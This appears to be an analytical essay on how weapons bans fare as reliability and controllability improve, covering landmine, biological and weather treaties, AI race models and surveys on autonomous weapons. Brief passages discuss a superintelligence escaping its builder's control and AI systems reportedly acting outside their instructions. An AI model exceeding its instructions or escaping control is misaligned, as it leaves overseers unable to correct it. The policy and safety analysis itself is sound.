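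| Agreement | Weapon | What a state may keep or use |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention VIII, 1907 | Unanchored contact mines | Those that become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them |
| | Anchored contact mines | Those that become harmless as soon as they break loose |
| | Torpedoes | Those that become harmless after missing |
| CCW Amended Protocol II, 1996 | Scattered anti-personnel mines | Those of which at most 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most 1 in 1,000 still works after 120 days |
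| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Anti-personnel mines | None, apart from a few for training in clearance |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Munitions that scatter explosive bomblets | Those with fewer than ten bomblets, each weighing over 4 kg, able to detect and attack a single target, and fitted with electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation devices |

Of 10,000 scattered mines, the 1996 standard allows 1,000 to remain undestroyed after a month and 10 to still work after four months. If the self-destruct device only just meets its standard and fails independently of the backup device, the backup may fail in no more than 1 per cent of the remaining mines. About 3,000 mines would have to pass testing without a single failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than one in a thousand would still work after four months.

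The 1997 treaty abandoned this approach and banned all anti-personnel mines, including those that reliably destroy themselves. During the negotiations the United States sought an exception for self-destructing mines that it packed together with anti-tank mines, but the other governments refused. Reliability was only part of their objection, because even a mine that works as designed can be set off by a child as well as a soldier.

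The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan would not give up mines and stayed outside the 1997 treaty, but all five later joined the amended protocol, which has rules about how long mines can stay dangerous. This is fairly strong evidence that a reliability standard can attract states that would reject a ban.

The 2008 convention combines the two approaches. It bans cluster munitions except those with all five of the features in the table, and it sets no maximum failure rate. An inspector can count bomblets and look for a self-destruct device much more easily than test thousands of weapons, but the device can still fail. The same five states and Ukraine remain outside this convention.

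### What happens to a ban when the weapon improves

The balloon ban rested on unreliability and, as one would expect, lost the support of major powers as aircraft improved. Self-destructing mines were already available when the landmine treaty was signed in 1997, but most governments banned them anyway because they had come to object to the weapon itself. Project Ploughshares suggests that negotiating humanitarian limits can even lower a weapon's perceived value, noting that armies once considered landmines and cluster munitions indispensable.

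Such a ban can still lose members for other reasons. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. Mines had not become much more reliable, but after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine these governments had come to think they might need them. A rise in a weapon's military value threatens a ban, and better engineering is only one possible cause of such a rise.

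A reliability standard is easier to keep than a ban as weapons improve, because nobody has to renegotiate it. If no existing weapon can meet the standard, it works as a ban until someone builds one that does. But the standard must measure the property that causes the harm. If the 1899 conference had required aircraft to be steerable, the rule would have permitted the bombers that later destroyed cities, because they could be steered but could not bomb accurately.

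Standards also have political drawbacks. They favour countries whose industries can build the better version, and a government can present its compliance as proof that the weapon is acceptable. Campaigners may reply that a weak rule prepares the way for a ban. Project Ploughshares notes that less restrictive agreements preceded all six of the weapons treaties it examined. But it looked only at cases where a treaty was reached, and the five large states outside the landmine treaty have so far not moved from the standard to a ban.

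### Misjudging how well a weapon will work

Governments have to guess how reliable a weapon will be before it is in use, and they both overestimated and underestimated aircraft. The German government investigated Count Zeppelin's airship design in 1894 and refused to pay for it. The French war ministry stopped funding Clément Ader's aeroplane after watching a trial in 1897. Auguste Beernaert, who chaired one of the commissions at The Hague in 1899, later recalled that many delegates had thought steerable flight impossible.

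By 1907 some people had gone to the other extreme and predicted that within four or five years the air would be as full of airships as the streets were of cars. One Austrian statesman thought that aerial warships would make all other weapons obsolete.

Governments that underrate a weapon sign a ban easily, as they did in 1899, and are likely to regret it when the weapon improves. Governments that overrate it may refuse to sign, although exaggerated fear can also lead states that expect to be the victims to support a ban. In either case, an observer can learn little from the delegates' confidence. Crozier's advice to stay "within the limits of our knowledge" was sensible, but his forecast that better aircraft would be more humane was wrong for a long time.

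### Limits on AI as error rates fall

If this history is a guide, some limits on military AI will lose support as the technology improves. This is most likely for bans that governments accept because the software makes too many mistakes, such as a ban on autonomous weapons justified by their failure to distinguish soldiers from civilians. As error rates fall, the weapons become more useful to commanders and the main objection to them weakens.

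Governments might then replace a ban with a standard. Following the model of the 1907 mine rules, they could require an autonomous weapon to shut itself down within a fixed time after losing contact with its operator. A maximum rate of mistaken attacks would be harder to write, because a mine's timer works much the same way everywhere, while a program's error rate depends on where an army uses it and what the enemy does to deceive it.

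A system can also improve by a standard that covers only its error rate and still make more errors. Suppose it attacks the wrong target in 5 per cent of 1,000 strikes, or 50 strikes. If engineers cut the rate to 0.5 per cent and the army, now trusting the system, orders 20,000 strikes, the number of errors doubles to 100.

Limits based on human dignity do not depend on error rates. Project Ploughshares suggests dignity as a reason not to let machines decide whether people live or die, and a machine that always hit the right person would still be making that decision. But better performance makes such a limit harder to defend. If autonomous weapons killed fewer bystanders than soldiers do, opponents of a ban could say that it was causing civilian deaths. Poortugael's objection to attacks from above also did not depend on accuracy, but the commission adopted Crozier's five-year limit.

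Concerns about stability are more varied. Those about mistakes, such as a warning system reporting an attack when there is none, should ease as reliability improves, but others get worse. A program that always found missile submarines would be more dangerous than one that usually missed them, because the country that owned the submarines could no longer count on being able to strike back. As the program improved, a rival would become more interested in limiting it, and its owner would become more reluctant to give it up.

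## Weapons whose effects escape their user's control

A reliable weapon can still do damage that nobody can direct or stop. Whether this makes a limit on the weapon easier to negotiate depends on who suffers the damage.

Weapons whose effects escape control sometimes harm their user. At Loos in September 1915, the British army released chlorine, and some of it drifted back into British trenches. The accident gave Germany no reason to want a ban, and it gave Britain a reason to find a better way of delivering gas. British artillery was soon firing gas shells. Other weapons, such as landmines, mainly harm bystanders, so most of the pressure to ban them comes from outside the armed forces.

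A third kind of weapon carries shared-loss risk, which is the chance that it will endanger everyone, including the state that uses it. If a disease used as a weapon might spread around the world, each government has reason to fear its own weapon as well as its rival's. Only this risk gives rivals a common reason to abstain, though that reason may not be strong enough.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its biological research to defensive work, such as vaccines. His statement was unusually plain for a government about the risk its own weapons posed to itself as well as its enemies. He said that they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics.

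Nixon's government had other reasons. It could already deter a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Diseases take days to develop, which makes them a poor way to stop an advancing army. Some advisers also feared that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

The renunciation also went beyond weapons that could cause epidemics. It covered anthrax, which hardly ever passes between people, and in February 1970 Nixon extended it to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, which cannot spread from one victim to the next.

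The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. Its parties promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The programme prepared smallpox, plague and anthrax for use as weapons. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) note in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that much of the work took place in closed cities that most maps did not show.

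The programme endangered the country that ran it. Anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 100 people, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, although investigators documented fewer than 70 deaths. Such accidents are hard to rule out even in well-run laboratories. A study that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite found about one accidental infection for every 100 years of full-time work in American high-security laboratories. At that rate, a programme with 5,000 full-time laboratory workers would have about 50 infections a year on average, though few would start an outbreak.

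### Weather as a weapon

Between 1967 and 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to increase rainfall over North Vietnamese supply routes. In 1977 states signed the Environmental Modification Convention, which bans the hostile use of techniques that manipulate natural processes, such as the weather or ocean currents, if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe".

The negotiators agreed that "widespread" meant several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" meant months, or about a season. A few weeks of extra rain over one valley might therefore still be legal.

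The treaty forbids only deliberate harm to another party, even though a state that altered the climate could hardly confine the effects to its enemy. It does not restrict research, or peaceful projects that might go wrong and damage everyone's climate. Negotiators who mainly feared shared losses from an accident would probably have covered both.

Governments gave up little by agreeing to the 1977 Environmental Modification Convention, because no army could steer a storm or set off an earthquake on demand then, and none can now. The convention fits the theory that states ban weapons of low value at least as well as it fits the theory that they ban weapons they can't control.

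### What uncontrollability adds to low value

A weapon's low value explains why a government would give it up, but not why it would object to a rival keeping it. If Nixon's government had mainly feared that Soviet germs would start a global epidemic, it would have had good reason to insist on inspections. It accepted a treaty without them, which suggests that it didn't expect Soviet cheating to make much difference. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the Soviet Union would almost certainly have refused inspectors, and Nixon's government may have thought a weak treaty was better than none.

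Uncontrollability is a better explanation for why armies have rarely used disease as a weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the argument that biological weapons are quite likely to infect their user, which would explain why states have held back even though the Biological Weapons Convention is weak. Japan, the main exception, spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War and reportedly infected many of its own soldiers.

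A ban may also be more likely to survive technical progress if the weapon's effects are hard to control. The ban on bombing from balloons lost support as aircraft improved. Biologists can now do far more with germs than they could when the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, yet no state has left it. Making a germ more infectious makes it a more powerful weapon but also a greater danger to whoever releases it. That danger can help preserve the ban only while attackers cannot protect themselves. Moral revulsion may explain the convention's survival just as well.

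The shared danger did not stop the Soviet programme, partly because much of the danger was avoidable. Anthrax does not start epidemics, and a government can vaccinate its own troops. Smallpox is harder to explain this way. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who left for the United States in 1992, said that planners kept it for total war. The risk of a later epidemic would deter a government much less if it already expected to lose its cities.

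Keeping a weapon is also less dangerous than using it. Soviet leaders could treat the stockpile as insurance and accept a small risk of accidents each year. They seem to have thought the United States was cheating too. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists cited fear of American progress as a reason for putting speed before safety.

A shared danger can even weaken enforcement. A state's threat to answer a breach by releasing a contagious disease is hard to believe if the disease would also harm that state.

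### Racing to the Precipice

During the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the first atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he privately urged the government to wait for more calculations. Those calculations made the danger look very unlikely, but some scientists kept worrying until the first test was over. The government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got with its own bomb.

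Researchers have since built formal models of such choices, mostly with AI in mind. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner builds a safe system with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

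Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 1, a team is indifferent between a disaster and its rival's success.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also raises the risk of disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so the cost is *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

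*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

and if this is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows only its own capability and in which everyone knows everything. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Range of capability *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
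| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The teams take large risks even though a disaster would harm them all equally. In these examples, the race becomes more dangerous with more enmity between teams, more competitors, and more information about rivals' progress. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to skip precautions, while one that knows it is far ahead can be careful.

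Emery-Xu and colleagues object that, in the model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, so a team slightly ahead may still lose. The model also has no stage at which the teams can agree to slow down, so it describes what negotiators are trying to prevent but does not show whether they could succeed.

### Information and risk

Emery-Xu and colleagues add the missing luck. Two states again trade safety against speed, but a lead improves a state's chances without guaranteeing victory. If the states' net performance levels are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

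1 / (1 + *e*^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 60 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 2, and 98 per cent if *m* is 20.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety adds more to the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether rivals should know each other's capabilities. In one of the article's numerical examples, open knowledge is safer than secrecy when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Even close rivals gain little by skimping on safety when luck matters a great deal, but if a small lead settles the race, two states that discover they are level will both take large risks.

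Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness tends to be low early in a race, when nobody is sure which research will succeed. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was possible, and American spending rose sharply. If AI follows the same course, exchanging information about capabilities will be safer at the beginning of a race than near the end, which is an argument for negotiating early.

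The model assumes that both states are already committed to the race and know how decisive it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge both limits and suggest studying what happens when states can make agreements. Their historical cases also fit the model only loosely. One is the missile race of the late 1950s, in which the United States built up quickly because it wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. This case illustrates the danger of secrecy, but the main risk was war, whereas the model concerns accidents with a new technology.

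Two other results conflict on how a state behaves when it falls behind. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), however, participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. People playing a game have much less at stake than governments, but the experiment is a reason to doubt that laggards will calculate as calmly as the model assumes.

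### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two claims made by advocates of an AI race. One is that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental tasks, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their survival.

They argue from these premises that racing is self-defeating. A system able to overpower every army would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. To give a decisive advantage, the system would have to improve too fast for rivals to catch up, which would leave its makers little time to work out how to control it. Rivals that saw it coming might attack first. Even an obedient system would give a few of its operators enormous power over their own country.

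The resulting situation, they argue, is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to being the only one with the weapon but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustration, restraint by both is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint pays if

10*p* ≥ 2*p* + (1 − *p*),

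which is true whenever *p* is at least one ninth. On these numbers, a government needs only about 11 per cent confidence in its rival. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, no amount of confidence would be enough in a single round.

Katzke and Futerman also use an example to show how the argument can fail. Suppose the United States estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers China's success as bad as losing control, it will build superintelligence. An agreement that reduced the 20 per cent to below 10 would reverse the decision.

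The argument is aimed at people who accept its premises, which is its main weakness. A government may believe in the decisive advantage but trust its own engineers to keep control. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that a race threatens all the racers, but expect policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence to dismiss the threat as science fiction. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The two sides disagree more about the size of the payoffs than about game theory.

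Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) later modelled this explicitly in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They assume that a racing state has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and ask how bad the catastrophe must be, compared with the benefit of winning safely, before a state prefers to pause.

For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, the formulas give two thresholds for how large a catastrophe must be, relative to the prize, to make pausing worthwhile. The threshold is about 1.6 times the prize if the rival pauses and about 8.9 times if the rival races. Below 1.6 both states race, and above 8.9 both pause without needing assurance that the other will. Between these values, each state does what it expects the other to do.

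Inequality between the states can produce a worse result. If the leader would win about 88 per cent of the time when both states made the same choice, then only the leader pauses when the harm from a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of the prize. The laggard has little chance of winning if it makes the same choice as the leader, so it gambles on overtaking the leader during the pause. In the preprint, Roussel and colleagues assume that a catastrophe would do both states the same objective harm, and they leave for later work the possibility that the states disagree about how much.

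### A worked example with differing beliefs

The following example, made for this reference, shows why such disagreement matters. Two states could each deploy a dangerous system. A state that deploys alone gains 5 if nothing goes wrong, and a catastrophe costs each state 100. If neither deploys, both get 0. With a probability *p* of catastrophe, sole deployment is worth

5(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 5 − 105*p*.

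Abstaining is therefore better if *p* is above 5/105, or about 4.8 per cent. A state that believes the risk is 2 per cent expects to gain 2.9 by deploying alone, while one that believes it is 10 per cent expects to lose 5.5. Only the second abstains, although a catastrophe would harm both equally.

Now suppose that the first state deploys anyway. The worried state still puts the risk at 10 per cent. If it stays out and no catastrophe happens, it loses 10 because its rival has the system and it does not. Staying out is then worth

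0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−100) = −19.

If it joins in, its loss without a catastrophe falls to 3, but a second system raises the risk to 12 per cent. Joining is worth

0.88 × (−3) + 0.12 × (−100) = −14.64.

The worried state joins, although it thinks deployment is a mistake. The table shows its payoffs.

| The worried state's choice | Rival abstains | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | −19 |
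| Deploy | −5.5 | −14.64 |

If both states believed the risk was 10 per cent, they would face the same payoffs. Mutual restraint would be stable, because neither could gain by deploying first. Mutual deployment would also be stable, so restraint would not be guaranteed. Each state would abstain only if it thought the other was at least 44 per cent likely to abstain. This threshold is much higher than the 11 per cent in *The Manhattan Trap* because here the loss from being left behind is large compared with the loss from deploying alone.

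In deciding whether to join, the extra risk matters more than the total. Joining adds only 2 percentage points to a danger the rival has already created, and it would have to add about 6.5 before staying out became the better choice. A government can honestly say that a technology threatens everybody and still conclude that its own restraint would hardly reduce the threat.

Negotiators could try to change the sceptic's estimate, for instance by sharing evidence of accidents. They could also offer the sceptic concessions in return for abstaining. The sceptic expects to gain only 2.9 by deploying alone, so the worried state could offer more than that and still be much better off. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a similar bargain, in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. But the sceptic in the example could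 just as easily be the leader, which may have less to gain from what its rival can offer.

### What better control would change

Engineers are trying to make AI systems easier to direct and stop. If they succeed, limits on AI could become harder to negotiate. In the worked example, if the risk from one system falls to 1 per cent and the risk from two falls to 1.2 per cent, deploying alone is worth 3.95. If the rival deploys, staying out is worth −10.9 and joining about −4.2. Each state now does better by deploying, whatever the other does, so the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and assurances about the rival's intentions are no longer enough. A limit would again depend on how soon each side could detect cheating.

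Nuclear tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive fallout over the countries that carried them out as well as over other countries. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned these tests but allowed tests underground, where the fallout was much easier to contain. This removed most of the shared harm, and the United States and the Soviet Union both kept testing until the early 1990s.

Better control, like falling error rates, makes a weapon more useful to commanders, so a government may lose its fear of a technology and gain a reason to want it at the same time. It may also lose that fear too early. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in making AI follow human aims could make governments complacent.

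But better control also helps negotiators, because a state cannot promise restraint on behalf of a system it does not control. A government that wants to comply may still fail if its AI systems act outside their instructions, as Rendall and colleagues say some AI systems did in incidents reported in 2026.

Suppose two states sign a limit and each has a 5 per cent chance per year of breaking it by accident. If the accidents are independent, the chance that neither state has one in ten years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If each state's yearly risk is 0.5 per cent, that chance is about 90 per cent. Accidental breaches are dangerous because the other side may take them for cheating and respond in kind. They also make it easier for a state that cheats deliberately to claim that its breach was an accident.

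Better control therefore weakens the motive for a limit while making the limit easier to keep. It may end restraint among parties that abstain only because they fear a shared catastrophe, but it will help parties that want a limit for other reasons, such as the cost of an arms race, keep their promises. Negotiators who rely on the shared danger need to reach agreement after governments come to believe in it but before engineers remove it, and they may not have much time.

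## Whether governments and publics respond to usefulness and risk

The arguments so far assume that support for a ban falls when people expect a weapon to be useful and rises when they expect it to fail. Researchers have tested this assumption for autonomous weapons, mostly by surveying the public. There is less evidence about governments, even though they sign the treaties.

### Which governments want a ban

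In *Predictors of Support for a Ban on Killer Robots* (2021), the political scientist Ondřej Rosendorf asked which characteristics of states predict support for banning autonomous weapons. In a passage from his conclusion reproduced by Altmetric, a service that tracks online mentions of research, he refers to an "asymmetry in preferences" among states. He thought it would be extremely difficult to bring in the most relevant countries, including Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States, if campaigners kept insisting on prohibition.

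The same four states had already refused to support treaty negotiations in 2018, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Global poll shows 61% oppose Killer Robots*. The campaign added that these states and China were investing heavily in weapons with less and less human control. The governments that expect to gain most from these weapons therefore seem least willing to give them up, as Royse's claim predicts.

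This pattern has other possible explanations. The four states all have powerful armed forces or dangerous neighbours, and all have stayed outside the landmine treaty, so they may dislike humanitarian limits on their forces in general. A government with no plans to build autonomous weapons also loses little by calling for a ban, so its support does not show that it has weighed the weapons' usefulness or risks.

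### Usefulness and American opinion

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about autonomous weapons and why. About 55 per cent opposed them. Supporters mostly hoped to save American lives, and few mentioned foreign civilians, according to Good Authority, a political science website.

In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Michael Horowitz then tested whether this opposition depended on the weapons' usefulness. He gave some Americans no context and told others, for example, that the weapons would protect American troops or were more effective than the alternatives. He reports that support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. He used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, so his percentages may not match those for the whole country.

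In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz had tested only favourable scenarios, none of which mentioned malfunctions or dead civilians. She also thought he was measuring when people set their moral views aside, not the "public conscience" that the Martens Clause refers to. Horowitz answered that her survey had already shown that people were opposed, so he wanted to find out how firm their opposition was. He strongly suspected that unfavourable scenarios would increase it.

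The size of the effect is also in dispute. Carpenter reports that 48 per cent of Horowitz's respondents opposed the weapons and 38 per cent supported them when given no context, and that 50 per cent still opposed them after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. If those figures are right, the favourable scenarios won over undecided people but hardly any opponents. Later researchers, however, say the same experiment showed that opposition weakened substantially.

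Horowitz's scenarios are a more realistic guide to a political debate than Carpenter acknowledges, because a government that wants a weapon will say that it saves soldiers' lives. But campaigners will talk about malfunctions, and Horowitz's experiment cannot show which side would persuade more people.

Public support for military AI also depends on what rivals do. *Adopting AI* (2023) cites a 2018 survey in which 30 per cent of respondents supported developing AI for warfare, rising to 45 per cent if adversaries were developing it too. Horowitz said in a lecture that moral qualms disappeared once people heard that adversaries were deploying autonomous weapons, according to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a report in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News. The 2018 survey found a smaller shift, since 45 per cent is still a minority. Its results suggest that the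 public would accept a limit more readily if it also bound the country's rivals, and that support for the limit would weaken if a rival cheated.

### Accuracy and the choice between two drones

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested the effect of expected failure. In June 2022 they recruited 999 American adults through an online platform, with quotas for gender and party. Participants read about a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria, in which a commander wanted to strike a suspected training camp in a village. They said whether they preferred the commander to use a drone whose human pilot chose the target or one whose computer program chose it.

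The researchers randomly varied what participants read about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. Some groups read that the two drones had been equally risky in past operations, and others read that the piloted drone had been somewhat or much riskier. In the control group, which read no figures, only 7 per cent preferred the autonomous drone.

The article reports the differences between groups as odds ratios. If 20 people in 100 choose something, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 0.5, so one person in three chooses it. The shares in the last three rows of the table are this report's own estimates, calculated by applying the odds ratios to the 7 per cent in the control group.

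| What participants read | Odds ratio compared with the row above | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| No figures on risk | – | 7% |
| Both drones equally risky | 2.0 | about 13% |
| Piloted drone somewhat riskier | 10.2 | about 61% |
| Piloted drone much riskier | 1.2 (not statistically significant) | about 66% |

Only a small minority of participants preferred the autonomous drone until it was described as modestly more accurate than the piloted one, when a majority did. A larger advantage in accuracy added little support. About a third of participants still preferred the piloted drone when it was much more likely to hit civilians by mistake.

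Part of the initial opposition came from a belief that autonomous drones are more likely to misidentify targets. When the researchers asked another 300 Americans to estimate that risk, the average answers were about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. But people who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the piloted one, so fear of error does not explain all of the opposition.

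The experiment is limited as evidence about bans. Participants had to choose one of two weapons for a single strike, and someone who prefers the more accurate drone in that situation might still want a treaty against autonomous weapons. Participants also read error rates that were stated as established facts. In a real dispute, manufacturers and critics would probably offer conflicting figures, and people might trust neither.

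### Results from other countries

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka later worked with Anja Dahlmann on a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They preregistered it by recording their plan before collecting data. They varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Peace Research Center Prague's short summary of the study, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk. The type of enemy did not significantly affect support, which makes it less likely that earlier studies inflated support by using terrorists as targets. Support was higher in China than in the other three. The summary gives only the direction of these results, so it does not show whether the effect of accuracy was as large as in the first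 experiment.

A broader survey seems at first to contradict the finding on risk. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 poll of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

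People who saw more benefits in AI were more supportive of its military uses. Support across the six uses was 0.45 points higher for each extra point of perceived benefits, and 0.17 points higher for each extra point of willingness to use military force. Contrary to what the researchers expected, people who saw more risks in AI were also slightly more supportive, by 0.10 points.

The questions about risk covered unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to human existence. They didn't cover whether a weapon would hit the wrong target, so the result doesn't show that people want weapons that fail. People who consider AI dangerous may think their country needs it because rivals will have it, or may think it can do both great good and great harm. Jungherr and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart, because they questioned each person only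 once and did not vary what respondents read.

The questions about benefits were equally general, such as whether AI would bring economic growth, so the survey is only indirect evidence that military usefulness increases support. It does show that the public's view of military AI may depend partly on how well civilian AI turns out.

Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was among people within the same country. Neither the survey nor the experiments included Russia, Israel or South Korea, so they cover only one of the four states that Rosendorf thought hardest to bring into a ban, the United States.

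### Objections that remain when the machine is more accurate

Opponents of autonomous weapons often give reasons that greater accuracy would not address, such as the objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill. In a 2020 poll that Rosendorf and colleagues cite, 66 per cent of opponents said such weapons would cross a moral line, 53 per cent that they would be unaccountable, and 42 per cent that they might malfunction. These answers suggest that most opponents would still object if the weapons were better engineered.

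The drone experiment suggests that even a modest difference in risk can outweigh many people's moral concerns. A month afterwards, 836 of the participants answered questions about human dignity, such as whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. Those more concerned about dignity had been less likely to prefer the autonomous drone, but many had still preferred it when the piloted drone was modestly riskier. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 71 per cent saw no difference between the two drones in respect for human dignity, although 41 per cent thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing.

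Accountability affected support for autonomous drones less than the poll suggested. More than half of the people in the separate survey thought it would be harder to hold someone responsible for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred. In the main experiment, people who read that the drones were equally risky and that officers would be held responsible for unlawful deaths were no more willing to use the autonomous drone than people who read only that the risks were equal. They may have doubted that officers would be held responsible, or they may care about accountability but not enough to change their choice.

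Jungherr and colleagues found a more durable but narrow objection, which was opposition in principle to lethal autonomy. People who held it were no less supportive of military AI across the six uses taken together, but they were less supportive of the system that destroyed enemy units on its own. Even for that system, support was about four times as strongly linked to perceived benefits as to opposition in principle. The researchers note that the system they described was defensive, and that an offensive one would probably have drawn more opposition in principle.

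Two surveys of Americans in *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) help explain these mixed results. Moral conviction was common, but some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. A person can therefore have moral objections to autonomous weapons but also moral reasons to accept them if they kill fewer civilians. Campaigners who assume that every moral objection is permanent will overestimate how lasting their support is.

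People can nevertheless remain averse to a type of weapon after learning its effects. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, asked 1,046 American adults to compare military strikes that varied randomly in weapon, civilian casualties and effectiveness. Casualties mattered most, but when the other features were the same, people preferred conventional weapons to cluster munitions, and cluster munitions to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They often supported a less effective or deadlier strike because it used a weapon they disliked less.

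The study did not include autonomous weapons. Chemical and nuclear weapons have been notorious for decades, and autonomous weapons may never become as notorious. Only a third of participants rejected the more accurate drone, though this may be an early sign of aversion to autonomous weapons.

### How far public opinion affects negotiations

Campaigners use polls to press governments for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that opposition in international surveys had risen from 56 per cent in January 2017 to 61 per cent in December 2018, and called for "bold political leadership". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch coordinated, had commissioned the later survey.

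Some research suggests that leaders respond to public opinion. Allison and colleagues cite one study in which senior politicians changed their views on international issues after seeing data on public opinion, and another in which public resistance made military officers wary of recommending force. A third found that the public's preferences could affect policymakers' willingness to support the use of nuclear weapons. These studies make it plausible that public opinion influences arms control, but they concern leaders' opinions and decisions about using force, and do not show a government changing its position in treaty talks.

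The record on autonomous weapons shows little sign of such a change. Carpenter found in 2013 that most Americans opposed the weapons, but the United States refused to support treaty negotiations in 2018. A 2019 poll published by Stop Killer Robots found that 73 per cent of Europeans favoured a ban, when only 30 countries worldwide had called for one.

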